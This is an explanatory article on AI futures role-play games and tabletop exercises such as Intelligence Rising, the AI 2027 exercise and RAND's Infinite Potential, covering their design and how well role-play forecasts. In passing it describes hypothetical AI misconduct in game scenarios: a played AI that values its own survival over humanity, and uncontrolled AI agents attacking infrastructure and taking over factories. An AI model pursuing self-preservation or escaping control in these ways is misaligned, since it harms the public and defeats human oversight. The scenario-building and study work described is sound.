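# Role-play games and public workshops about the future of AI

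## What AI futures exercises are and how a session runs

AI futures exercises are sessions in which people work through what might happen as artificial intelligence advances. In most of them, participants play roles, such as the president of the United States, the head of a Chinese technology company or sometimes an AI system, and go through several years of imagined AI development in an afternoon. In others, members of the public discuss possible futures as themselves. The role-play exercises with the fullest public record are Intelligence Rising, which researchers in Oxford and Cambridge developed in the late 2010s; the tabletop exercise that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, built around its scenario *AI 2027*; and Infinite Potential, a series of games at RAND, the American policy research organisation.

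In an illustrative turn of Intelligence Rising, four teams of two or three people play the US government, the Chinese government, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent. The teams bargain with one another, then each writes its orders in secret. The Chinese government orders a hidden cyber operation to copy Alphabet's research. Alphabet tries to hire away a rival's best engineers. Tencent moves its researchers on to a secret project, and the US government orders hackers to target that project. The facilitator, who runs the session, collects the orders, works out all the results together and announces the new state of the world, but tells the results of secret moves only to the teams concerned. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, and their paper *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) lists all these kinds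 of move among those that recurred. The games took almost 200 hours in all, or between four and five hours each on average.

The prize in the game is radically transformative AI (RTAI), meaning AI that would change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The firms with a real chance of building it are frontier laboratories, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models. Each firm must also decide how much effort to put into alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals and values people intend.

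After the last turn, the group holds a debrief, in which the facilitator reveals whatever was hidden. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020), players then judge how well their role did by its own goals, say what surprised them, and record any ruling they disagree with. The paper describes this stage as crucial, partly because players can use it to challenge the facilitator's own biases and gaps in knowledge.

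### Role-play, tabletop exercise, wargame, matrix game, workshop

People in this field use several names loosely, and often for the same event.

In a role-play game, people take the parts of real actors and make the decisions they think those actors would make. Avin and colleagues asked players to pursue their role's goals and respect real-world constraints, but not to be too cautious. They wanted about one action in ten to be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening.

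A wargame is a simulated conflict or crisis in which the players' decisions affect what happens next. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) mentions warfare in its definition, though the ministry acknowledges that no single definition is generally accepted. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* covers any representation of conflict or competition in which people make decisions, meet some resistance, and have to respond to the consequences. By this definition, the AI role-play games are all wargames, even when players command no military forces.

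A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based session of a few hours in which players respond to a developing scenario. Gruetzemacher and colleagues rank it by cost between the decision game and the full-scale wargame. In a decision game, the cheapest of the three, players read a prompt, say what they would do and explain why, usually without affecting what follows. A full-scale wargame can take more than a year to plan and needs a staff of note-takers and adjudicators. The word "exercise" can mislead, because NATO's wargamers reserve it for events that check whether people follow the plans and procedures they have learned, as opposed to wargames, in which players are supposed to think for themselves. No established procedure exists for a race to RTAI, so an AI tabletop exercise is a wargame in this sense.

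In a matrix game, a player proposes an action and gives reasons why it should succeed, other players give reasons why it should not, and a quick ruling follows. Chris Engle invented the format in 1988. In the version that *Free Engle Matrix Games* sets out, the "matrix" is the scenario, meaning the background facts from which players draw their arguments, and players roll dice to see whose argument prevails. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use the term differently, for games in which the adjudicator scores actions on a grid of resources, so it helps to check which kind a designer means.

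Public workshops cover the same subject as these games but are run very differently. Members of the public, often recruited to be representative, watch a film, read scenarios or hear from experts, and then discuss the subject. They speak as themselves instead of playing roles, and nobody decides what their choices lead to.

| Format | Usual length | What participants can do | How outcomes get settled |
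|---|---|---|---|
| Decision game | One to two hours | Answer questions about a given situation | Usually not at all; the answers feed a discussion |
| Tabletop exercise | A few hours | Act within a role, often with a limit on moves per turn | By one facilitator, sometimes with rules or dice |
| Matrix game | A few hours | Propose anything they can argue for | By the group's view of the odds, often with dice |
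| Full-scale wargame | Several days, sometimes over a week | Make detailed moves in large teams | By a staff of adjudicators, often with rules or computer models |
| Public workshop | A few hours to several days | Discuss and give opinions as themselves | No adjudication |

Role-play has no row of its own because it is a way of taking part, and designers use it in most of these formats.

### Three ways to settle one action

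Adjudication means deciding the outcome of an action, and it probably shapes what a game produces more than any other design choice. For example, in the Chinese government's attempt to copy Alphabet's research, each team might have a score for cyber power, with China on 4 and Alphabet on 3.

A rule might give the win to the higher score. The theft then succeeds in every run (one complete playing of a game) in which the scores are 4 and 3. Everyone can check the ruling and also plan around it.

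With dice, the Chinese team might roll one die for each point of cyber power and succeed if any of them shows a six. Four dice give a chance of 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%. If fives also count, the chance rises to 1 − (4/6)⁴, or about 80%. The difference comes only from the designer's choice of threshold, since China, Alphabet and network security are the same in both cases. The 2020 version of Intelligence Rising settled research projects in a similar way, with one die for each unit of AI talent a team put into a project.

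A facilitator who relies on judgement would ask the Chinese team how it plans to get in, recall that Alphabet spent the previous turn tightening its security, and perhaps decide that the hackers steal some research papers but not the trained model. Neither the simple rule nor the dice allowed for that partial success. But the ruling depends on what the facilitator believes about corporate security. Avin and colleagues say the outcomes of their early, unstructured games depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", which they tried to improve by keeping up with AI research.

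Military handbooks classify adjudication a little differently. The UK Ministry of Defence calls adjudication by judgement "free" and adjudication by fixed rules "rigid". In semi-rigid adjudication, the adjudicator may overrule the result the rules give, and in consensual adjudication, players and adjudicators decide together. Any of these can use dice, and the ministry thinks chance must feature in some form because it features in war. It also warns that adjudicators can become the dominant player, and that if they nudge results towards the average, they can hide how badly a plan would fare with a little bad luck.

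NATO Allied Command Transformation considers adjudication good if players and sponsors trust the results, even if the game doesn't match reality exactly. That seems a sensible standard for a training day, but it is a weak one for learning about the world, since players may trust a ruling simply because they share the facilitator's assumptions.

Most AI games mix the methods. In Intelligence Rising, research follows a technology tree, a fixed chart of possible AI advances and their prerequisites, while the facilitator rules on open-ended moves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their own facilitators ruled differently on significant questions, such as what happens when a government nationalises a company and how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be.

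### What a game can be for

Ellie Bartels, co-director of RAND's Center for Gaming, distinguishes four purposes of policy games, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. A game can explore a system by drawing out how experts think a problem works and might develop. It can compare conditions, for example by running the same AI race with and without a ban on chip exports to see whether players decide differently. It can look for new options that break with current policy. Or it can evaluate decisions against a standard, such as whether a team playing an AI laboratory kept to its published safety commitments. All four need someone to collect data during play. *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, published by War on the Rocks, advises sponsors that broad questions mostly yield topics for later analysis, while focused ones more often yield specific hypotheses.

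A fifth purpose is teaching, which Bartels has written about separately. At one end of her range are "mini-games" of ten or fifteen minutes, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The teacher controls everything, so students learn little beyond what the teacher intended. Role-playing games with many parts let players bring in what they know and teach one another, but no instructor can check everything they tell each other. Bartels warns that play can strongly reinforce wrong lessons, so she recommends some form of correction afterwards. She also thinks these role-playing games suit experienced players better than beginners.

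Long-standing advice holds that one game can serve several purposes only to a degree. Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College wrote in 1966 that designers do better to choose between giving players experience and giving commanders information. Intelligence Rising does some of both. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it as primarily a teaching tool that aims to explore plausible AI futures and raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. They also use it as a source of information, drawing conclusions about real AI strategy from what happened in play.

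### Where the games came from

The format goes back to the Prussian army. An officer named von Reisswitz and his son wrote rules for manoeuvring troops in a *Kriegsspiel*, or war game, and in 1824 the chief of the Prussian general staff saw it and recommended it to the whole army. Smith and Barker, of Cranfield's defence school, date Reisswitz's rules to 1811, while Avin and colleagues place the beginning in the late 18th century. After 1870 some players dropped the rules for resolving battles and let an umpire decide from precedent, experience and debate. Wargame Developments' *Types of Wargame* lists this form as free Kriegsspiel, and the umpire's role closely resembles that of the facilitator in an AI game. According to The Washington Times (2020), RAND has made tabletop war games for the Pentagon since the 1950s. In that decade its staff also began to play out political crises, with people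 standing in for governments. Companies took up the method to rehearse mergers and competitors' reactions, and RAND Europe lists climate, health and disaster response among the later subjects. The method was applied to AI in July 2017, when Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk tried out an unstructured role-play about AI strategy. More than 30 events followed, each with 3 to 70 participants. In 2019 a five-day design workshop turned the role-play into the structured game Intelligence Rising.

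### From the world or from the rules?

People who run, fund or criticise these exercises disagree about what they are good for. Some hold that role-play shows how rivals will act. Ruhnke, a game designer, offers a reason to think so, which is that a game is a simplified model of strategic interaction and people tend to be good at simulating other people. Others hold that only the players benefit, by coming to understand the problem better whether or not the story they played was accurate. Still others regard the games as a form of persuasion, in which the rules lead players to certain conclusions and the players believe them because they lived through them. The designers of Intelligence Rising come fairly close to this last view themselves, since their stated aim is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk.

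Official doctrine gives only limited support to using wargames to foresee what rivals will do. Both military handbooks state that wargames do not predict, and the British one adds that a game can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable. Researchers at the Hoover Institution similarly see the main value of wargames in understanding the behaviour and choices that led to an outcome.

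The disagreement is partly about where a game's outcomes come from. During the Second World War, the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit played out night attacks on convoys. The unit inferred from the games that German submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships to fire, rather than firing from outside the convoy, and this proved correct. The rules represented decision times, tactical doctrine and communications, while the submarines' position emerged during play.

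In most games of Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw companies outrun governments, which reacted late. They also report that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The result may well be true of the real world, but the games cannot establish that, because they would have produced much the same result even if it were not. A result that comes from a game's design, rather than from anything true of the world, is an artefact of the rules.

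If most outcomes are artefacts of a game's design, the games reveal little about rivals, and players may learn something false. The games would persuade them just as well. Players may have a good deal of influence over which teams ally with one another, but they probably have much less over the pace of AI progress, which a fixed chart and a few dice mostly determine.

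## How Intelligence Rising, the AI 2027 exercise and RAND's games are built

The three best-documented exercises differ widely in how much the designers settle in advance, and therefore in how much players can change. In Intelligence Rising, players decide which AI systems get built and when, within a chart of possibilities. In the AI 2027 exercise, a forecast sets the pace of AI progress and players decide how to respond. In RAND's games, the designers write the course of the crisis in advance, and players advise an imaginary president.

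### Versions of Intelligence Rising

The project began in 2017 with a three-player role-play that "did not end well", according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's page *Intelligence Rising*. In the unstructured games of the next two years, players chose their own parts, which ranged from heads of government to arms makers, advocacy groups and the United Nations, and they could attempt anything. A game ran for four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. Sometimes the facilitator spent 15 to 30 minutes with each player beforehand, working out which questions interested them and who their character was.

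Avin and colleagues reproduce the final state of the world from one of these games, in which three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 unemployment was 17.1%, a universal basic income kept most people content, and someone had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Sources in the story were between 25% and 75% confident that the AGI was safe.

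The 2019 workshop cut the cast to eight characters in four teams: the US president and secretary of defense, the Chinese president and defence minister, and the chief executive and head of AI research at both Alphabet and Tencent. Each player got one sheet describing their character and another describing their organisation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that in the earlier free-form games, teams that had neither advanced AI research of their own nor the authority to govern it had little to do and rarely affected the outcome. The small cast is a reasonable way to keep a four-hour game moving, but the case for it relies on the early facilitators' judgement of what those other teams could achieve.

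A second workshop followed in February 2020. Because of the pandemic, the team began testing an online version that April, run mainly on Google Slides and the chat service Discord. This version simplified the technology tree, spelled out how a team could win and how everyone could lose, and added "concerns", predefined harms tied to particular uses of AI, which players can spend actions to reduce. In-person games returned in 2022, with players still viewing the game materials on laptops or phones. The facilitators preferred these games because people paid more attention and made more inventive moves, and because one room was easier to follow than many parallel video calls.

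Also in 2022, the developers set up a charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, to run and develop the game. A year later they added a counterpart to the technology tree, a "policy tree" that lays out policies for governing advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left games with this addition out of their analysis, so the findings from their 43 games apply to the earlier design. CSER now lists five versions for different audiences, including an educational board game, a free-form role-play for large groups and another for AI researchers and senior decision-makers.

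The companies have changed too. Microsoft sometimes replaces Alphabet, and Baidu sometimes replaces Tencent. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* mentions OpenAI and DeepSeek among the possible teams.

### The scores, the chart and the ways to win

Every team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence over opinion, talent and law), cyber power and budget. It also has a stock of AI talent, the researchers it can assign to projects. The player slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, list what each score is for. For example, a team with a large budget can hire talent or build up its other powers.

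Research moves along the technology tree, which has two lanes in the online version. One covers language and models of how the world works. The other covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, in increasingly complex environments. Both lanes have numbered levels, and the fourth leads to RTAI, which is either an AGI that pursues goals on its own or "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of specialised systems that can together do as much.

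Players earn rewards as they make progress. On the sample cards in the slides, a general language model gives its developer one extra point of talent. It also makes possible a text-completion product, worth a point of budget, and automated propaganda, worth a point of soft power. Because talent produces the next advance, an early lead in research tends to grow.

A team wins if it develops RTAI safely, or if one of its powers stays three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability, a score all the teams share, falls to zero, or if anyone builds RTAI without sufficient safety measures. The 2020 version had a forerunner of the stability score called "world chaos", which rose with the side effects of AI and when hype about AI distracted governments.

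Under these conditions, the teams compete but also share a problem. A company that races can win outright, but a mistake harms all four teams.

### One turn of Intelligence Rising

Each turn takes about half an hour and represents two years, and the games often cover ten to fourteen imagined years. Here is how a turn in the middle of a game might go, with invented details.

The facilitator opens with the news that Alphabet's latest language technology is in use everywhere and that automated propaganda has become a concern. A US presidential election is also due. Each turn covers two years, so an election comes every second turn, and the US team may then have to represent an administration with different views. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that who holds power in Washington tends to be one of the biggest variables in the game.

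Alphabet then offers the US government help with cyber defence in return for light regulation, while the two governments discuss a treaty under which nobody would advance AI capabilities until the matching safety research is complete.

When the teams write their orders, each has two policy actions, at least one of them public, and must assign all its AI talent, openly or in secret. The limit of two actions deliberately forces teams to choose, so a government that wants to sign a treaty, fight propaganda and strengthen its networks has to leave one of those undone that turn. In this example, the US team uses one action on the treaty and the other to take control of Alphabet. China signs the treaty and quietly builds up its cyber power. Alphabet announces a joint safety institute and secretly tries to hire Tencent's best people.

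The facilitator now works out the results with six-sided dice, counting a 5 or a 6 as a success. Suppose each point of talent gives a team one die, as in the 2020 version, and a single success is enough. If Alphabet has six points and puts them all into the next technology, it has a 91% chance of getting it. If it moves two of them to safety research, that chance falls to 80%, and it gains a 56% chance of completing a safety technology. The loss looks small for that gain, but it looks larger to a team that suspects Tencent of putting everything into the same technology.

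Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that if the US team tries to take over Alphabet, facilitators may also require it to pass an internal stability check, representing opposition in Congress, and then a contest of soft power, representing the company's challenge in court. In their account, complete nationalisation is acceptable in China but not in the West.

If the treaty goes through, the facilitator may run a defection check. The signatories hear how easy cheating would be, and each then says in secret whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is harder if the signatories put more effort into verification, so a team that wants the treaty to hold has to spend scarce actions on inspections as well as on signatures. A facilitator who skips the check has to decide some other way whether the treaty has any effect.

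Finally, the facilitator tells the story of the two years and adjusts the scores.

On the last turn, each team that has built RTAI makes its own additional roll to find out whether its system is safe. If any team fails, the story ends badly for everyone. Two teams that each have a 70% chance of a safe system would both succeed only 49% of the time. Teams can prepare by researching the safety technologies in the tree, but the facilitator usually still asks for a roll even when they have kept to a treaty and waited until they had high confidence in the system.

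### The AI 2027 exercise

The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise has far fewer rules and starts at a much later stage of AI development. In the version described in the project's *About Us*, play begins in April 2027. An American company has just built a "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. China has stolen the AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and can run a copy. AI is speeding up AI research in both countries.

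The organisers chose this moment because they regard it as the last point in their scenario that comes close to a robust prediction. They think major government intervention is unlikely before then, as is security good enough to keep China out. After that, they expect governments to consider extreme moves, and they would rather see what players do than write it themselves. The starting point can vary. In *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event listing by a Montréal community for AI safety, ethics and governance, play starts in January 2028 with an AI that works like a remote employee.

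In the Montréal session, the roles are the US government, the leadership and the safety team of a leading AI company, China, the press and public, and the AI systems. Sessions elsewhere have added a role for Europe or a single player for the whole AI safety community. Players have no scores and no list of permitted moves. They say what their character does, and the facilitator, whom the Montréal listing calls "Reality", plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. A turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months, compared with two years in Intelligence Rising. A session can therefore follow a single crisis closely, but it cannot show how policy builds up over ten years.

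In the AI 2027 exercise, AI abilities improve each round at the speed forecast in *AI 2027*, unless players reach an international agreement to pause. Players don't have to allocate researchers for AI to improve, whereas in Intelligence Rising a team that puts its talent elsewhere gets no new technology. The organisers of the AI 2027 exercise have run one variant in which a competent American president, deeply worried about AI, leads an agreement to pause, and another in which the Chinese leadership has that attitude and competence.

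One player plays the AI, which is unusual among these games. Steven Adler, an AI researcher, took that role at a table of about a dozen players, whose other roles included the US president and the president's chief of staff. He began by rolling dice to determine what the AI valued. The possible results range from goals that match what people intend to goals that conflict with those intentions, with mixtures in between. Adler's AI was not evil, but it would choose its own survival over doing right by humanity if it could not have both.

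The roll decides whether the first very powerful AI systems in the game share human values, a question that the organisers and Adler himself think nobody can yet answer. It does not determine how clever the AI is. Adler's character gained abilities every round, but he still thought at his usual speed, and he points out that an actual superintelligence would have better plans than his. One player also has to represent a great many systems. Some sessions divide the AIs into factions that have different instructions and come into conflict.

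The AI Futures Project says its exercise takes four hours with 8 to 14 people and has been run more than 30 times. More than a dozen exercises, with hundreds of different people, informed the *AI 2027* scenario itself. The scenario now sets the starting position and pace of the exercises, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

### RAND's Infinite Potential games

Players in RAND's games act as members of a simulated Principals Committee, the group of senior officials within the National Security Council that considers national security questions and advises the US president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario in full. Between 10 and 16 people take part for two hours, with no preparation. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called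 the meeting. Players represent the interests and responsibilities of their post but need not imitate anyone who has held it.

The story is set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like the present. In the first of two turns, an expert briefs the committee on a huge cyberattack that has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who launched it. Players ask questions, discuss their goals, weigh courses of action drafted by their imaginary staffs, and recommend a response. In the second turn, set a week later, the committee learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through digital systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. The agents' motives are unknown, and they do not communicate. Players advise the president again and look back at their earlier advice. In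 some sessions they also consider what someone could have done to prevent the crisis.

All the players in these four runs sat on the same committee. Nobody played the AI or China, which was one of the suspects. The second turn was written in advance, so the agents were loose a week later whatever the committee recommended in the first, and no plan could avert or worsen the crisis. If a wargame needs decisions that affect what happens next, these exercises barely qualify. Some RAND groups do not take roles and instead draw on their own knowledge and experience, which is close to how a public workshop runs.

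RAND's researchers expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, and they want to know what officials would wish they had prepared. A fixed script suits this aim because it gives different groups nearly the same problem (the team made small changes between runs), so analysts can compare their answers. A simulated opponent would make the crisis more realistic but would also make the answers harder to compare.

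Note-taking is more systematic in RAND's games than in the other two exercises. A dedicated notetaker records the questions central to the discussion, the capabilities players wished the government had, and the "playbooks", or ready-made response plans, they thought someone should write. The notes include needs that players only implied, which leaves some room for interpretation. Analysts then compare the notes across runs. For *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, RAND's 2026 report on 26 economic and social crisis games, the team used a standard template, had an internal AI tool combine the notes, and then reviewed the result for accuracy and completeness.

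The series covers many crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a game in which a simulated National Security Advisor was again the facilitator. China announces a $200 billion effort to reach AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims to have reached it already and asks Washington for support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) deals with biological threats.

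When the first of these reports came out, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to 13 or 14 players per two-hour session. The number of runs has probably grown since, to hundreds according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page.

### The three designs compared

| | Intelligence Rising | AI 2027 exercise | RAND's Infinite Potential |
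|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | US and Chinese governments, and usually one technology company from each country | US government, a leading AI company, China, press and public, the AI systems | Members of the US Principals Committee; in some runs, players as themselves |
| Fixed in advance | Technology tree, scores, ways to win and lose | Opening situation and default pace of AI progress | The events of both turns |
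| Adjudication | Facilitator, with dice and some rules | Facilitator, with dice for uncertain outcomes | None; an expert briefs players on the next stage |
| Record | Facilitator's form, some reports to clients, player surveys | Organisers' summary and players' own accounts | Dedicated notetaker; comparison across runs |
| Usual size and length | 8 to 12 players, four to five hours | 8 to 14 players, about four hours | 10 to 16 players, two hours |

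After a game of Intelligence Rising, facilitators were encouraged to fill in a form listing the main events and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage, treaties and competition for talent. They filled it in for 17 of the 43 games and wrote a report for the client after about a quarter of the games. The published findings on many of the other games therefore rely on the memories of the three people who ran them.

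Designers and players disagree about how long these games need to be. Gruetzemacher told Axios that his team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten Intelligence Rising and that "it just doesn't work", although Axios also mentions a version that takes about three hours. RAND keeps its games to two hours by leaving out negotiation between teams and nearly all adjudication. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* had played both an hour-and-a-half AI safety "megagame" (a role-play for a large group) and an AI Futures session of more than six hours, and thought they had perhaps learned about as much from each. The same player complained that in both games the person in charge had to make hurried rulings on creative strategies.

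### Who else runs AI games

Other organisations have begun to hold their own exercises, often for a particular profession. In spring 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise for people from government, universities and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes the exercise. Participants spent part of the day in smaller groups, and staff from Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight unit, facilitated two of the groups.

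That September, 19 leaders of the animal protection movement met in Warsaw for a tabletop exercise on AGI and animal welfare, which *AGI animals wargame* describes as the first of its kind. The exercise was about how campaigning would fare while governments were preoccupied with great-power rivalry and food security.

The AI Futures Project lets other groups run its exercise, as the Montréal session shows, and will also send someone to run it on request. In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the project asked for help building an online version. Intelligence Rising has already been run online. Players kept getting distracted by email, and facilitators had to follow several video calls and a stream of private messages while also inventing the game's news.

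## The view that role-play reveals how rivals will act

Avin and colleagues present role-play as a way to predict a possible future. They credit the method with "a track record of high forecasting, strategic and educational utility" in fields such as business, medicine and politics. If they are right, a laboratory that wants to know how a competitor or a government will respond to its next move should put people in those roles and watch what they do. Military doctrine is more cautious, but a serious argument and some experiments support the claim.

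### What a single analyst cannot do

The argument starts from the fact that several actors determine the outcome. Parson (1996), in *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?*, separates ordinary uncertainty, such as how the climate works, from strategic uncertainty, which is about how other people will react to what one does. For example, nobody can work out what an American carbon tax would achieve without considering how OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, would respond. An economist can project how a market with thousands of buyers and sellers will react without thinking about strategy, but can't do the same for a few large actors that each make a handful of big choices, as in a race between leading AI companies and their governments.

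Edward Parson, then at Harvard, thought the usual tools of policy advice were bad at anticipating how rivals will act. The people who build a computer model decide what questions it answers when they design it, so it cannot turn up an option that nobody put in. Experts on an advisory panel could speculate about how a particular government would behave, but if the panel reports to a political body, the speculation is likely to offend someone in the room. Players in a role-play game have more freedom to speculate, because the situation is hypothetical and they are promised that nobody will quote them by name.

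In another work of 1996, the chapter "What Can You Learn from a Game?", Parson set out when a role-play is suitable. Avin and colleagues summarise his three conditions:

- Key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several agents.
- The choices open to those agents are ambiguous or poorly known.
- Large numbers of complex organisations may have to work together.

They add two more conditions from J. Scott Armstrong, who studied forecasting methods: large changes should be likely, and the decision-makers should be in conflict. If only small changes are likely, a forecaster can extrapolate from history instead.

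AI development seems to meet all five conditions. But the conditions only identify problems that other methods handle poorly, and a game can be the best tool available for such a problem and still give wrong answers.

The next step in the argument is that players who commit to moves produce options no analyst would have listed. The best-known version comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist who won the Nobel prize in 2005. In a 1987 essay on war games, quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2020), he argues that games can do something ordinary analysis can't, because nobody, however rigorous, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". He grants that games also motivate people and let them try out policies they would not yet want to propose seriously, but he doesn't count those benefits as evidence for this claim.

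Suppose an analyst planning an American offer to pause AI development lists three Chinese responses: accept, refuse, or accept and cheat. In a game, the person playing China might accept on condition that inspectors also visit American data centres in third countries. The US team then has to reply, which creates a situation that neither side had thought of analysing. A colleague reading the analyst's memo might have suggested the same condition, so some of the benefit comes from having a second person. Schelling's argument is strongest for later moves, since they only make sense after the earlier ones.

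None of this shows that the real Chinese government would ask for those inspections. Schelling's argument is a reason to expect a game to produce a longer list of possibilities, but it doesn't show which of them are likely. Parson similarly saw most of the value of past games in creativity and insight, according to A Horse of Peas' *Parson* (2007), a blog post on the chapter. He thought complex games unsuitable for most experiments because nobody can repeat them under controlled conditions. The claim that role-play forecasts what rivals will do therefore needs separate evidence.

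### Students against game theorists

When the New Zealand government split up its state electricity generator in 1999, a private competitor called Contact Energy had its executives play the managers of the generating companies. In the game, the executives behaved so differently from how they thought the market should and would work that the company ignored the result. A manager later said that the exercise "had already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". One company's recollection is weak evidence, since managers have less reason to describe a role-play that misled them.

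*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) reports both this story and a proper test. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in Wellington, used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. British Steel's decision on new plants, for example, became a decision by a company called Zenith. Four of the conflicts, and most of the data, came from Armstrong's earlier work.

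Each player read a description of one role and then a description of the conflict. Players formed groups with one person in each role and negotiated, usually for up to an hour. The group then matched its decision to one on a short list. If time ran out, the players chose the decision they thought they would have reached. Most players were university students, whom the researchers recruited because they were available.

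Other people forecast the real decision from the same material without role-playing. Some had no special knowledge and used their own judgement, and the others were 21 game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically. Green compared 158 role-plays involving 933 people with 207 forecasts from unaided judgement and 99 from game theorists. The table gives the percentage of each that matched the real decision.

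| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists and a government, over financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| A manufacturer's proposal for a joint sales arrangement | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| American football players and team owners, over revenue | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| A steel company's investment in new plants | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| A drug company's board and the users of one of its drugs | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
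| Nurses and management, over pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

Role-play was more accurate than unaided judgement in all six conflicts and more accurate than the game theorists in five. The exception was the drug company case, where all the players were on the same board and nobody played the consumers. *Assessing Game Theory* (Armstrong 2002), a commentary on the study, set this case aside. In the other five, role-play was right 61% of the time and the game theorists 28%, which is about chance. Role-play's result for the artists' protest was weak, but 13 of the 14 groups chose either the real outcome, in which the government gave in, or something similar.

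The choice of conflicts might have disadvantaged the game theorists, so in a follow-up, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (2004), Green added three conflicts of the types they preferred. Across these three and five from the earlier research, 62% of 105 role-plays matched the real decision, compared with 31% for game theorists and 32% for students using their own judgement. By then Green was calling the method "simulated interaction".

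Later work also tested the common advice to stand in the other person's shoes. Avin and colleagues, summarising this research, report that experts and novices alike forecast very badly when they imagined the other side's position on their own. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, report that groups of novices who took the roles in the same nine conflicts and dealt with one another were right 60% of the time. This is probably the best single piece of support for the view. It suggests that forecasts improve because participants have to respond to other people, and that thinking harder about the rival is no substitute.

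The results are tentative because all of these studies come from Green, Armstrong and their colleagues and cover only about nine conflicts. Green pooled the forecasts to test for statistical significance, but forecasts of the same conflict are not independent, since they share a description and a list of options. Counting conflicts instead of forecasts is more cautious. If role-play and unaided judgement were equally good, role-play would win all six conflicts about one time in 64. If role-play and the game theorists were equally good, role-play would win at least five of six about one time in nine. The follow-up also favours role-play but reuses most of the conflicts.

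Hindsight may also have affected the results, because someone who writes up a finished dispute knows which details turned out to matter and may include them without meaning to. This may have raised the overall scores, but it can't easily explain the gap between the methods, since everyone in the studies worked from the same descriptions. The football case is somewhat reassuring, because Armstrong drew its description from magazine articles published before the negotiations began, and role-play still got 60%.

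### From a pay dispute to an AI race

Like the AI race, these conflicts had a few decision-makers with a lot at stake. The students' ordinary backgrounds are also encouraging for AI games, which rarely include real officials. In the steel case, Green gave the role of chairman to "natural leaders" and the financial and planning roles to "quantitative experts" in eight groups. Five of those eight got the decision right, as did five of the other nine. But playing a steel executive is probably easier than playing the Chinese leadership, and taking a role can bias a player's judgement.

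Green's groups made one decision, whereas an AI game can run through a decade of them, so errors add up. If players got each of five successive decisions right 64% of the time, independently, they would get all five right about 11% of the time. Guessing, at 27% per decision, would get all five right about once in 700 attempts. Role-play could therefore be much better than guessing at every step and still usually predict the wrong sequence of events.

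The options also differ, and here the two halves of the case conflict. Green could calculate percentages because he already had a list of possible decisions that included the right one. Schelling valued games for producing options that nobody had listed, and a game open enough to do that cannot be scored in Green's way. The early AI games were of this open kind, and Avin and colleagues acknowledge that the variety of scenarios made patterns difficult to identify.

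Finally, Green's conflicts were already over, so the facts students were given about the nurses' dispute stayed true while they argued. In an AI game, the facilitator or the rules must supply invented facts about the future, such as what an AI system can do in six years, and players respond to those. Avin and colleagues say they assume fairly rapid progress, partly to make the game more dramatic, and point out this bias in every debrief. Even someone who played the US president with perfect accuracy would show only what the president would do in that imagined world.

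### Rubel on the knowledge a game can yield

Robert Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, makes a more modest claim for games in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006). He counts knowledge as valid if it is useful for solving problems. He thinks a game can give such knowledge, but that it is conditional and needs judgement to apply. He calls this knowledge "indicative". A game can indicate what might happen and how some causes might lead to some effects, but it can never truly predict, because real events also depend on countless accidents that no decision-maker controls.

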